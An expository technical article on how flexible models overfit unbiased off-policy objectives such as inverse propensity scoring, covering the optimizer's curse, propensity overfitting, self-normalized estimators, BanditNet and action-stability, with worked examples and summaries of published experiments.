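# How flexible models exploit statistically unbiased training objectives

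## What an unbiased objective guarantees, and what optimization does to it

Training adjusts a model to make a number computed from data, the training objective, as low or as high as possible. Often the data do not come from the situation the designers care about. For example, an advertising company has records of the ads its old software chose and wants software that chooses differently. A developer has text sampled from an earlier version of a language model and wants to improve the current one. Statistical formulas can correct for this mismatch, and many are unbiased, meaning that for a model fixed in advance, they give the right answer on average over all the datasets that could have been collected.

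Training searches through many models for the one with the best score on a single dataset, and that score is partly due to luck. If the model is flexible, meaning it has enough capacity to fit each training example separately, luck can improve the score a great deal. Researchers say that such a model "exploits" the errors of the estimate, a term that describes what optimization does and implies no intent.

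### Risk, estimators and policies

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model did on one case. The risk of a model is its expected, or average, loss over the distribution of cases it would meet in use. Nobody can compute the risk directly, because nobody has all those cases. The empirical risk is an estimate of it from the training data. In the simplest setting, this is the average loss over the recorded examples.

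An estimator is any rule that turns a dataset into an estimate, and its estimates vary from one dataset to another. Bias is the average estimate over repeated datasets minus the true quantity. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. For a fixed model, the mean squared error equals the squared bias plus the variance, so an unbiased estimator can still have a large error. For example, a rule that returns 100 half the time and −100 the other half is an unbiased estimator of zero.

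A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each context. For an ad system, the context is a visitor on a page and the action is an ad. A language model is also a policy, where the context is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. People who work with policies often use rewards instead of losses. The expected reward of a policy is its value. If the loss is the negative of the reward, maximizing value is the same as minimizing risk.

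### From importance weights to inverse propensity scores

Logged data show the outcome of only the action that was taken, a gap that ordinary training data don't have. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010) studies the example of a search engine that displays ads. The log shows whether the visitor clicked on the displayed ad, but not whether they would have clicked on a different one. The older policy that chose the ads is called the logging policy, and the probability with which it took the recorded action is called the propensity.

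Call the logging policy $\pi_0$, the new policy $\pi$, and the reward for action $a$ in context $x$ $r(x,a)$. In that context the new policy earns $\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,r(x,a)$ on average. Multiplying and dividing each term by the logging probability changes nothing:

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,r(x,a)=\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,r(x,a).$$

The right-hand side, however, is an average over the actions of the logging policy, and the log contains exactly those. The ratio inside it is the importance weight: the probability of a data point under the target distribution divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, state the same identity for losses. Replace the expectation with an average over $n$ records, write $p_i$ for the propensity of the $i$-th, and the result is inverse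 propensity scoring, or IPS:

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\,\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{p_i}.$$

Suppose a site has two ads, and its logging policy shows ad A with probability 0.9 and ad B with probability 0.1. After 10,000 visits, the log holds 9,000 showings of A with 270 clicks (3%) and 1,000 showings of B with 50 clicks (5%). The site can use this log to estimate the click rate of a new policy, which shows A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8, without running it. Each record of A gets the weight 0.2/0.9, about 0.22, and each record of B gets 0.8/0.1 = 8. The weighted clicks come to 60 for A and 400 for B, and dividing the total of 460 by 10,000 visits gives 4.6%. This matches the rate calculated directly from the two ads' click rates, 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 5% = 4.6%.

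This works only if the log meets two conditions. First, the propensities must be known, or estimated with some error. Second, the logging policy must give a positive probability to every action that the new policy might take and that could earn a reward, as Owen (2018) requires in *Monte Carlo* when proving that the estimator is unbiased. If the site had never shown ad B, a policy that always shows B would have weight zero on every record, so its IPS estimate would be zero after any number of visits. Swaminathan and Joachims note that with such gaps it is easy to construct problems in which learning stays suboptimal even with unlimited data.

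### What a few large weights cost

An action can be possible under the logging policy but so rare that the guarantee is of little use. If the site shows ad B once in 1,000 visits instead of once in ten, about ten of 10,000 visits feature B, and each of those carries a weight of 800. A single click on B then adds eight percentage points to the estimate. With ten showings and a true click rate of 5%, the most likely outcome is no clicks, which gives an estimate of about 0.6%. One click gives about 8.6%, and two give about 16.6%. Over many repetitions the estimates average 4.6%, as unbiasedness requires, but each one is off by about four percentage points or more.

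Effective sample size puts a number on the damage. Take $n$ independent values with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and average them with weights $w_i$, dividing by the sum of the weights. The result has variance $\sigma^2\sum w_i^2/(\sum w_i)^2$. A plain average of $m$ values has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives

$$n_e=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

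which is roughly how many equally weighted points the data are worth. With equal weights it is $n$. In the first version of the ad example it is about 1,550 out of 10,000, and in the second about 16.

Owen gives a case where a reasonable-looking choice did even worse. He wanted the probability that a ten-task software project, with random task times averaging a few days each, takes more than 70 days. Because this almost never happens, he drew the times from distributions with four times the mean and reweighted. The 10,000 draws had an effective sample size of 4.9, and one of them held 43% of the total weight. When he stretched only the four tasks on the project's critical path and took 200,000 draws, the effective sample size rose to 7,470. He also cites Chatterjee and Diaconis's result that the number of draws needed grows roughly as the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,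 which is the average logarithm of the importance weight under the target distribution. A divergence of 10 then requires roughly 22,000 draws, and a divergence of 20 requires nearly half a billion.

The effective sample size formula is a rough guide. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2022) traces it to a 1992 technical report by Augustine Kong and describes it as a practical rule of thumb. Owen points out that its derivation wrongly treats the weights as fixed and unrelated to the values they multiply. The formula can also give a high number when important data are missing. On the site that shows ad B once in 1,000 visits, there is about a 90% chance that B never appears in the first 100. All the weights are then equal and the effective sample size is 100, the maximum, even though the estimate leaves out the ad that the new policy shows most.

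### Validation and training

So far, we have treated the new policy as fixed. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) states explicitly that IPS is unbiased if the propensities are known and the candidate policy is statistically independent of the data. Training a policy on the logged data breaks this independence, because training makes the policy depend on that data.

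Chou, Niu and colleagues (2020) distinguish validation from training in *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead*. In validation, the model is fixed and the data vary, and standard inequalities guarantee that an unbiased estimate is usually close to the truth given enough data. Training instead fits the model to a fixed dataset. An estimator that behaves well in validation also behaves well in training when the model is simple, but may not when the model is complex.

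The direction of the error is predictable. Take any number of candidate models with true risks $R_k$ and unbiased estimates $\hat R_k$. On every dataset, the smallest estimate is no larger than the estimate for some particular candidate $j$. Averaging over datasets gives $\mathbb E[\min_k \hat R_k]\le R_j$. This holds for every $j$, including the best candidate, and the candidate that the search selects, $\hat k$, cannot truly be better than the best one. So

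$$\mathbb E\big[\min_k \hat R_k\big]\;\le\;\min_k R_k\;\le\;\mathbb E\big[R_{\hat k}\big].$$

The winning score is too optimistic on average, even though no single estimate is biased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis, where someone who picks the project with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed. The expected disappointment is the average amount by which the winner's estimate exceeds its true value. In the paper's simplest simulation, with three alternatives of equal true value, it is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. Differences in true value reduce the effect, though more slowly than the original paper reported. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations when the true values are one standard deviation apart.

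Choosing the best-looking policy from more candidates increases the overestimate of its quality. Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will then be about 3.2 too high on average. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) uses numerical integration to compute the expected maximum, which is 3.04 for 500 draws, 3.85 for 10,000 and 4.86 for a million. It grows slowly, roughly as the square root of twice the logarithm of the number of candidates. The overestimate is smaller when policies share most of their behaviour, because they then share most of their errors. If all 1,000 errors were identical, selection would cause no overestimate on average.

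Bastani and colleagues measured the effect by simulating the assignment of refugees to cities. The simulation closely matched a real programme, but was built so that no assignment rule could beat random assignment. A common method fits a model that predicts employment, chooses the assignments with the highest predicted employment, and then scores them with the same model's predictions. In the simulation, this method estimated gains of around 60% when the true gain was zero. Published estimates for real programmes, which use the same family of methods, range from 22% to 75%. To establish its gains properly, one of the teams behind these estimates has since produced others that do not rely on a predictive model. The errors in the simulation come from the predictive model rather than from IPS, and splitting the data does not remove them because the model is itself biased.

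With IPS, splitting the log does work. If the search uses one part and the final score comes from a separate part, the policy is fixed before the second part is used, so the score is unbiased again. The held-out data can reveal that the search fitted noise, but *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) stresses that correcting the evaluation does not improve a policy that was ineffective to begin with.

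### Why small classes of models are safe

When does the search itself come out well? Strehl and colleagues proved a guarantee for a finite class of policies. Their theorem also covers propensities that someone had to estimate, at the cost of an extra error term. With known propensities, all above some $\tau$, and rewards between 0 and 1, it is simple to state. Let the class contain $|H|$ deterministic policies and the log $T$ records. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy with the highest IPS score has a true value that falls short of the best in the class by no more than

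$$\frac{2}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|H|/\delta)}{2T}}.$$

For one fixed policy, every term in the IPS average lies between 0 and $1/\tau$, so Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average is likely to fall from its expected value. The union bound then adds up the chances of a large error over all $|H|$ policies, which limits the chance that any estimate is far off. If every estimate is close to its true value, the search cannot select a policy whose estimate is badly wrong. The bound has a factor of 2 because the estimate may be too high for the selected policy and too low for the best one.

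The bound on the shortfall depends on the number of policies only through its logarithm, so it grows slowly as the class gets larger. With a million records, a smallest propensity $\tau$ of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.046 for 1,000 policies and 0.059 for a million. The propensity matters far more. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.01 multiplies the bound by ten, to 0.46 for 1,000 policies, which is nearly useless when rewards cannot exceed 1.

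Now suppose a large neural network replaces the list, there are two ads, and the network can tell all $T$ visitors apart. It can then choose an ad for each visitor separately, which gives $2^T$ different policies on those visitors. The logarithm of that number is about $0.69\,T$, which cancels the $T$ in the denominator, so more data no longer tighten the bound. It stays at about $1.2/\tau$. With two ads, the smallest propensity is at most one half, so the bound on the shortfall is never below about 2.4. The bound still holds, but it is uninformative because the shortfall is measured on a scale from 0 to 1 and cannot exceed 1 anyway.

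*Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) restates the guarantee of Strehl and colleagues and says that it no longer holds for models of this kind. Training may still succeed without a useful bound. Large networks trained on complete labels are also too big for bounds that count models, yet they often generalize well. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found mixed results on whether the same is true of training on logged rewards.

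### Variance, missing floors and weights without effect

Complaints about unbiased objectives tend to run together several failures that have different causes and need different repairs.

IPS estimates can have huge variance even without optimization. The site that shows ad B once in 1,000 visits gets a bad estimate even for a single policy chosen in advance. Swaminathan and Joachims point out that the variance of IPS has no upper limit as propensities approach zero. More data reduces the variance, and so does capping the weights, though capping adds some bias. Optimization makes the problem worse because a search over noisy estimates favours the policies whose estimates are noisiest. A learner can also engage in propensity overfitting, which means raising an IPS score by changing the total weight on the recorded data instead of choosing better actions.

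Some unbiased estimates of a loss contain subtracted terms, which can leave the objective with no lower bound. The true loss cannot fall below zero, and neither can the average of the estimate over datasets, but on a single dataset a flexible model can make the subtracted terms arbitrarily large. The optimizer can then keep lowering the estimate indefinitely. Chou and colleagues observed an estimated risk become negative in this way, and the problem grew worse with more flexible models.

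The correction can also have no effect. Suppose the losses are nonnegative and a network can bring the loss on every training example to zero. Doing so minimizes the weighted sum of losses for any positive weights, so the weights need not affect the solution. Similarly, Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out that once a policy class can optimize the objective at each data point separately, its optimum does not depend on the importance weights. This can happen even when the weights are well behaved. Most of their experiments used a logging policy that chose uniformly among the actions, which is close to the best case for variance, and the networks that directly maximized the weighted score still did badly.

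## How a learner inflates an inverse propensity score

Propensity overfitting can occur even when the logging policy tries every action equally often and records every propensity exactly. Swaminathan and Joachims named the problem in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (2015) and explained it with a toy example. The inputs and actions are both whole numbers from 1 to $k$. The action that matches the input has a loss of −2, and every other action has a loss of −1. Inputs arrive uniformly at random and the logging policy chooses uniformly among the actions, so every propensity is $1/k$. The learner may pick any function from inputs to actions. The best function returns its input and has a true risk of −2, and no function has a true risk above −1.

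### Copying the log

The IPS estimate of a policy's risk is $\hat R(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_i \delta_i w_i$, where $\delta_i$ is the loss in the $i$-th record and $w_i$ is the record's importance weight. A deterministic policy has a weight of $k$ on the records where its action matches the logged action, and zero on the rest.

Suppose all the inputs in the log are different. A function that copies the logged action for each input has a weight of $k$ on every record. Every loss is −1 or −2, so the function's estimated risk is $-k$ or lower. With $k$ = 1,000, the estimate is −1,000 or lower, although the true risk cannot be less than −2. The copied actions are nearly all wrong, because a random action is right one time in 1,000.

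A log of 20 records has about an 83% chance of containing 20 different inputs. About 98% of the time, none of the 20 logged actions is right, so the best function disagrees with every record and its estimated risk is 0. In the remaining 2%, its estimate is −100 or lower, which brings the average over many logs to −2, as unbiasedness requires. The copying function gets a better score on every one of those logs.

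More data weakens the exploit slowly. Swaminathan and Joachims point out that if a log of $n$ records contains $\ell$ different inputs, some function has an estimated risk of $-k\ell/n$ or lower. With 100,000 records, all 1,000 inputs appear about 100 times each, so some function has an estimated risk of −10 or lower. By then the best function's estimate is usually within a few tenths of −2, so the learner still selects the wrong function.

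### Avoiding the log

Adding 2 to every loss gives the right action a loss of 0 and every other action a loss of 1. In ordinary supervised learning, adding a constant to every loss does not change which model has the lowest risk, but here it reverses the exploit. A function that disagrees with every logged action now gets the lowest possible estimated risk, 0, because its weight is zero on every record.

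This is easy to do even with 100,000 records. Each input has roughly 100 records, which cover about 95 different actions and leave about 905 unlogged for that input. Any function that picks an unlogged action for every input ties with the best function, and one chosen at random from these is wrong 99.9% of the time.

When the best function agrees with a record of the right action, the loss in that record is 0, and multiplying it by a weight of 1,000 still gives 0, so the function gets no credit for being right. With these losses, the estimate can only penalize a policy for taking logged actions that were wrong.

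### The average weight

Both exploits change the average importance weight on the log,

$$\hat S(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i.$$

For a policy fixed in advance, the average weight $\hat S$ has an expected value of 1, provided that the logging policy gives every action a positive probability. The logging probabilities cancel, so the expected weight in any context $x$ is $\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)=1$. A learner that picks its policy after seeing the log can move the average far from 1. On the log of 20 different inputs, the average weight is 1,000 for the copying function and 0 for the functions that avoid the logged actions.

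The same quantity explains why a constant matters. Adding $c$ to every loss raises the true risk of every policy by $c$, so their order stays the same. The estimate changes by a different amount:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(\delta_i+c)\,w_i=\hat R(\pi)+c\,\hat S(\pi).$$

$\hat S$ is 1 on average, so the two shifts agree on average. On a single log, the scores of policies with different average weights shift by different amounts. If none of the 20 logged actions is right, adding 2 to every loss moves the copying function's score from −1,000 to +1,000 and leaves the avoiding functions' scores at 0. A learner can improve its score by raising $\hat S$ when all the losses are negative, and by lowering $\hat S$ when they are all positive.

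Swaminathan and Joachims distinguish this from ordinary overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in the losses. Ordinary overfitting can make a bad model look perfect, but it cannot push the average loss below the lowest loss in the data.

The average weight should be close to 1, so a trained policy with an average far from 1 probably has an unreliable score. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) instead recommends checking the effective sample size, and follows Owen in rejecting an estimate when that size is below 1% of the number of records. Each check misses cases that the other catches. The copying function has a weight of 1,000 on every record, so it fails the average-weight check but has the largest possible effective sample size. If one record out of 1,000 has a weight of 1,000 and the rest have zero, the average is exactly 1 but the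 effective sample size is one record. A policy can also pass the average-weight check by avoiding the logged actions in some contexts and copying them too often in others.

### Dividing by the total weight

Since the expected weight is 1, dividing the true risk by it changes nothing: $R(\pi)=\mathbb E[\delta w]/\mathbb E[w]$. Replacing both expectations with averages over the log gives the self-normalized estimator, often abbreviated to SNIPS:

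$$\hat R_{SN}(\pi)=\frac{\sum_i \delta_i w_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The fractions $w_i/\sum_j w_j$ are never negative and add up to 1. The estimate is therefore a weighted average of the recorded losses, and it cannot fall below the smallest of them or rise above the largest. Adding a constant to the losses now has the right effect as well:

$$\frac{\sum_i(\delta_i+c)\,w_i}{\sum_i w_i}=\hat R_{SN}(\pi)+c.$$

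Every policy shifts by exactly $c$, so the order of the policies does not depend on the constant.

In the toy example with the original losses, the copying function now scores the average loss in the log, about −1, which is close to the truth. With 100,000 records, the best function agrees with about 100 of them, all with a loss of −2, so it scores exactly −2. A function that avoids the whole log has no score, because the formula gives zero divided by zero. A typical neural network gives every action at least a tiny probability, but shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't change the ratio. However, a function can still score −2 by matching one right answer and avoiding the rest of the log.

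Dividing by the average weight biases the estimate. With a single record, the weight cancels and the estimate is the recorded loss, whichever policy is being evaluated. The average of this estimate over many such logs is the risk of the logging policy, not the new one. As the log grows, the average of $\delta_i w_i$ approaches the true risk and the average weight approaches 1, so for a fixed policy the ratio converges to the true risk, which makes it a consistent estimator. The bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

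Accepting this bias can reduce the total error. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) compares an IPS-type estimator for ranked lists with and without self-normalization. For lists of 14 items, normalizing raised the squared bias from 1.05 to 4.04 but cut the variance from 313.7 to 6.5, so the mean squared error fell from 314.8 to 10.6. In a setting where the variance without normalization was only 0.31, the mean squared error fell much less, from 1.51 to 1.36.

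### The 2015 experiments

Swaminathan and Joachims tested the self-normalized estimator by substituting it for the IPS estimate in their earlier training method, POEM (policy optimizer for exponential models). POEM minimizes an IPS estimate with capped weights and a penalty on the estimate's variance. The new method is called Norm-POEM, and both methods train linear models.

The researchers used four public datasets in which each example can have several labels at once. An action is a complete set of yes-or-no answers for an example, so the TMC dataset, with 22 labels, has more than four million possible actions. For each dataset, they trained a logging policy on 5% of the labelled training data and ran it over the training set four times, recording each sampled action, its propensity and the number of wrong answers. They also ran each method with the losses shifted to be all positive and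 then all negative. The table gives averages over ten runs. Test loss is the expected number of wrong answers per example, and the final column shows results for a model trained on the complete labels.

| Dataset | Logging policy, test loss | POEM, positive losses: average weight / test loss | POEM, negative losses: average weight / test loss | Norm-POEM, negative losses: average weight / test loss | Full labels, test loss |
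|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 1.511 | 0.274 / 2.059 | 1.782 / 1.200 | 0.981 / 1.045 | 0.657 |
| Yeast | 5.577 | 0.028 / 5.441 | 5.352 / 4.520 | 0.821 / 3.876 | 2.830 |
| TMC | 3.442 | 0.000 / 17.305 | 2.802 / 2.152 | 0.938 / 2.072 | 1.187 |
| LYRL | 1.459 | 0.175 / 2.399 | 1.230 / 0.914 | 0.945 / 0.799 | 0.222 |

The average weights changed as expected from the toy example. With positive losses on TMC, POEM learned a policy whose average weight was 0.000 to three decimal places. It got 17.3 of the 22 answers wrong per example, while random guessing would get 11 wrong. The logging policy got 3.4 wrong, so reversing all its answers would get about 18.6 wrong. The learned policy was therefore not far from reversing the logging policy.

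With negative losses, POEM put too much weight on the logged actions but still improved on the logging policy in all four datasets. Norm-POEM reduced test loss by a further 4% or so on TMC and 13% to 14% on the others. Its larger advantage was that the constant hardly affected its test loss, which on TMC was 2.079 with positive losses and 2.072 with negative ones.

Without the variance penalty, the self-normalized method had a test loss of 3.609 on TMC, slightly worse than the logging policy, so normalization was not enough by itself. Norm-POEM was also faster than POEM, taking 228 seconds on TMC against 717, although each of its steps requires more computation. Swaminathan and Joachims found that POEM's parameters grew large because training pushed the probability of every training point with a negative loss toward 1.

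### Why the ratio does not split into minibatches

Norm-POEM uses the whole log for each parameter update. Neural networks usually train on minibatches, which are small random samples. This works when the objective is an ordinary average over records, because its gradient, the direction in which the parameters should change, is the average of the individual records' gradients. The gradient from a random minibatch is therefore right on average.

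The self-normalized estimate is a ratio of two sums. Write $F$ for the sum of $\delta_i w_i$ and $G$ for the sum of $w_i$. The gradient of the ratio is

$$\nabla\frac{F}{G}=\frac{1}{G}\left(\nabla F-\frac{F}{G}\,\nabla G\right),$$

so the contribution of any one record depends on the totals for the whole log. Normalizing within each minibatch does not fix this. In the extreme case of a minibatch with one record, the weight cancels, the estimate equals the recorded loss, and the gradient is zero.

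Joachims, Swaminathan and de Rijke (2018), in *Deep Learning with Logged Bandit Feedback*, proved that no other per-record formula works either. If one worked, its average over any log would equal the gradient of the ratio. For two logs that differ only in their last record, the shared records would contribute the same amount to both averages, so the difference between the two gradients would depend only on the two last records. But the actual difference also depends on the shared records, through $F$ and $G$.

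### BanditNet

The same paper introduced BanditNet, which replaces the division with a constant shift of the loss. Suppose somebody knew the average weight $S^*$ of the policy that minimizes the ratio. Among policies with that average weight the denominator is fixed, so minimizing the ratio is the same as minimizing the ordinary IPS estimate subject to $\hat S(\pi)=S^*$. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to add it to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda$, which gives

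$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(\delta_i-\lambda)\,w_i+\lambda S^*.$$

The last term doesn't depend on the policy. The remaining terms are the IPS estimate with $\lambda$ subtracted from every loss. They form a plain sum, so the objective works with minibatches.

Nobody knows $S^*$ in advance, so Joachims and colleagues train a network for each of several values of $\lambda$. They compute each network's self-normalized risk on the full training log and keep the one with the lowest risk. They prove that the average weight of the optimal policy rises with $\lambda$, so if the average is too low, they can try a higher $\lambda$ next.

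Rewriting the shifted objective shows what the constant controls:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(\delta_i-\lambda)\,w_i=\hat S(\pi)\left(\hat R_{SN}(\pi)-\lambda\right).$$

A policy that avoids the logged actions scores 0, and another policy can beat it only if its self-normalized risk is below $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is too low, avoiding the logged actions gives the best score. If $\lambda$ is higher than every loss, copying any logged action, even a wrong one, improves the score. In the toy example with losses of 0 and 1, setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 shifts them to −0.5 and 0.5, so the learner gains by copying right actions and avoiding wrong ones.

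Joachims and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a ResNet20, a standard image-recognition network. Their hand-written logging policy named the wrong class about 49% of the time. For each photograph, the log held the class the policy named, the propensity, and a loss of 0 if the class was right or 1 if it was wrong. The trained network had a test error between 13% and 8.2%, depending on the size of the log. With enough records, it did as well as the same network trained on the true labels.

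The researchers tried nine values of $\lambda$ from 0.65 to 1.05, and those between 0.8 and 1.0 worked well. With plain IPS ($\lambda=0$), the network did worse than the logging policy. They also tried setting $\lambda$ to the learned policy's own expected loss, a common choice in reinforcement learning. For their best networks this was between 0.083 and 0.130, far below the range that worked. Under the rewritten objective, a policy scores 0 when $\lambda$ equals its own self-normalized risk, the same as one that avoids the log, which may explain why larger values worked better. The problem is probably worse early in training, because an untrained network guessing among ten classes has a risk of about 0.9. If $\lambda$ is much lower than that, the network can improve its score immediately by shrinking its weights.

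The networks' average weights still had to be checked. Given the sampling error in this experiment, Joachims and colleagues advise discarding any network whose average weight falls outside the range 0.974 to 1.026.

### The same exploit with other networks

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Individualized Treatment Rules with Estimated Translated Inverse Propensity Score*, observed the exploit in recurrent networks, which read their input in sequence. In one task, the network read images of handwritten digits row by row and learned from the log of a policy that was right about 66% of the time. Training on plain IPS gave an average weight of 0.0061 and an accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 10.3% for random guessing. The network had learned to avoid the logged answers, which were usually right. With BanditNet's shift, the average weight was 0.926 and the accuracy was 93.1%.

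They then applied both methods to hospital records, which did not include the propensities, so they had to estimate them. The data covered 20,944 intensive-care admissions of patients with sepsis. The actions were 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The loss was 1 if the patient's organ function did not respond well and 0 if it did. The average loss under the physicians' decisions was 0.498.

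Plain IPS training produced a policy with an estimated risk of 0.009, which would mean that almost every patient responded well. But its average weight was only 0.018, and dividing the risk by that weight gives about 0.5, no better than the physicians. A separate estimate, which also used a model of patient outcomes, put the risk at 0.504. By the same separate estimate, the policy trained with the shift had a risk of 0.471. Its average weight was 0.438, and Wu and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap from 1 to their estimated propensities, which came from a model that predicted the physicians' choice correctly 57% of the time. Establishing that either policy would help patients would require a clinical trial.

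### Use in 2025 and 2026

Self-normalization remains common for evaluating policies. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, describe it as a standard tool, and *High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation without Sample Splitting using an Onsager Correction* (2026) tests a new estimator against it and other methods.

Jeunen and Gupta argue for replacing it with an additive correction. In terms of rewards, this is

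$$\hat V_\beta(\pi)=\hat V(\pi)+\beta\left(1-\hat S(\pi)\right),$$

where $\hat V$ is the IPS estimate of value and $\beta$ is a constant called a baseline. Because the expected value of $\hat S$ is 1 for a fixed policy, the correction is zero on average and the estimate stays unbiased. They prove that with the best choice of $\beta$ and enough data, its mean squared error is at least as low as that of self-normalization, which behaves in large samples like the same formula with $\beta$ set to the policy's true value. In practice, an analyst has to estimate the best $\beta$. Doing so from the same log brings back a bias of order $1/n$, unless the analyst splits the data. Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalization a convenient default for very small logs.

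Their proof concerns policies fixed in advance. Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* that, in training, the additive correction gives the same gradient as BanditNet's shift. Unlike the ratio, it therefore does not keep the score within the range of observed rewards. Gupta and colleagues also derived a formula for the baseline that minimizes the variance of the gradient, so there is no need to train a separate network for each candidate constant. In simulations of recommendation systems, their version learned better policies than BanditNet. Those policies were linear, however, so the result does not show how well the formula controls propensity overfitting in a large network.

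Aouali and Sakhi (2025), in *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, describe IPS-type objectives as still the dominant approach to learning from logs. They argue that a large number of actions creates a further problem for these objectives, because training can stall for a long time or settle on a poor policy even if the estimate is accurate. In their tests, with catalogues of 60,000 to a million items, simpler objectives that raise the log-probability of well-rewarded actions often produced better policies.

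In *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, Yuan (2026) trained small language models to choose among listed options by fitting the probability of each logged choice to whether that choice was right. Adding propensity weights did not improve the results. Yuan cites BanditNet as an alternative but does not test it.

Both ideas also appear in the training of larger language models. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) analyses training on old samples without importance weights, with a constant subtracted from every reward. A positive constant pushes the model away from the policy that produced the samples, and a negative one pulls it closer, much as BanditNet's shift does. *CRAFT* (2026), a training method for language-model agents, applies self-normalized weights within groups of attempts at the same task. Its bias is of order $1/G$ for a group of $G$ attempts, so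 it shrinks with larger groups but not with more groups of the same size.

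## Failures that remain after the weights are normalized

Self-normalization stops a learner from gaining by inflating or shrinking its total weight, but the learner still controls how that weight is spread over the records. A flexible model can fit its choices to the actions the logging policy happened to draw. It can also move weight away from cases that went badly, so that they drop out of the estimate.

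### Three sources of regret

To isolate the cost of copying random choices, Brandfonbrener and colleagues compare a log with an imaginary dataset that has full feedback, meaning that it shows the reward of every action in every context. Let $\pi^*$ be the best possible policy, $\pi_F$ the policy that a learner gets from full feedback, and $\pi_B$ the policy that it gets from the log. The regret is the expected shortfall in value of $\pi_B$ compared with $\pi^*$. If $\Pi$ is the class of policies that the model can represent, the regret is the sum of three terms:

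$$\underbrace{V(\pi^*)-\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}V(\pi)}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}V(\pi)-V(\pi_F)\big]}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[V(\pi_F)-V(\pi_B)\big]}_{\text{bandit error}}.$$

Approximation error comes from the limits of the model. Estimation error comes from noisy rewards and a finite number of contexts, and it would exist even if the learner saw the reward for every action. Bandit error arises because the learner sees the reward only for the action it took in each context, as in the "bandit problems" that give the error its name.

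Suppose there are two actions, which always give rewards of 1 and 2, and the logging policy chooses each with probability one half. With full feedback, every record shows that action 2 is better. With IPS, a network that can fit every record maximizes the estimated value by choosing the logged action each time. If the two actions were logged equally often, this copying policy has an estimated value of 3, while always choosing action 2 has an estimated value of 2. The copying policy's true value is about 1.5, so the bandit error is about 0.5. Neither noise nor extreme weights can cause this error, because the rewards are deterministic and every propensity is one half.

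### Action-stable objectives

Brandfonbrener and colleagues trace this error to the objective's lack of action-stability. An objective is action-stable at a data point if the same answer is optimal there whichever action the logging policy draws.

IPS fails this test. Each record contributes $r_i\,\pi(a_i\mid x_i)/p_i$ to the score, and this term depends on the policy only through the probability of the logged action. The best probability is 1 if the reward is positive and 0 if it is negative. In the coin-flip example, the best answer for a given visitor is whichever action the coin chose. If someone reran the logging policy on the same visitors, a network that fits every record would learn a different policy.

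A larger log does not necessarily help. Suppose a rule treats each new visitor like the most similar visitor in the log. If it is trained on the IPS objective, it repeats an action that was chosen by coin flip, so it is wrong half the time however many records it has. With full feedback, the same rule approaches the best policy as the data grow.

The problem is closely related to learning from wrong labels. Suppose that in every context the better action has a reward of 0.8 and the worse one 0.2, and that the logging policy takes the better action with probability 0.8. Reward divided by propensity is then 1 for every record, so the IPS score is the average probability that the new policy gives to the logged actions. Maximizing this score amounts to training a classifier with the logged actions as labels, 20% of which are wrong. A network that fits every label also memorizes the wrong ones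 and tends to do poorly on new cases.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the regret over the logged contexts when there are two actions. If $\tau$ is the smallest propensity, $\Delta(x)$ the difference between the two actions' expected rewards, and $p_u(x)$ the probability that the objective is unstable in context $x$, the expected regret is at least $\tau\,\mathbb E[p_u(x)\,\Delta(x)]$. In the coin-flip example this is 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5, which equals the regret of copying. The bound is highest when the logging policy chooses evenly between the actions, which is also when the variance of the weights causes the least trouble.

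### Regression on rewards

Value-based learning trains a network to predict the reward of each action in each context and then chooses the action with the highest prediction, rather than training a policy directly. The squared error at a record depends only on the prediction for the action the coin chose. It is smallest when that prediction equals the action's reward, which is 1 for action 1 and 2 for action 2. A network that predicts both rewards correctly is optimal whichever action the coin chose, so the objective is action-stable.

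The difference arises because a policy's probabilities must add up to 1. Raising the probability of the logged action lowers the others, even though the record contains no information about them. Reward predictions have no such constraint, so the prediction for an unlogged action can come from similar contexts where that action was logged.

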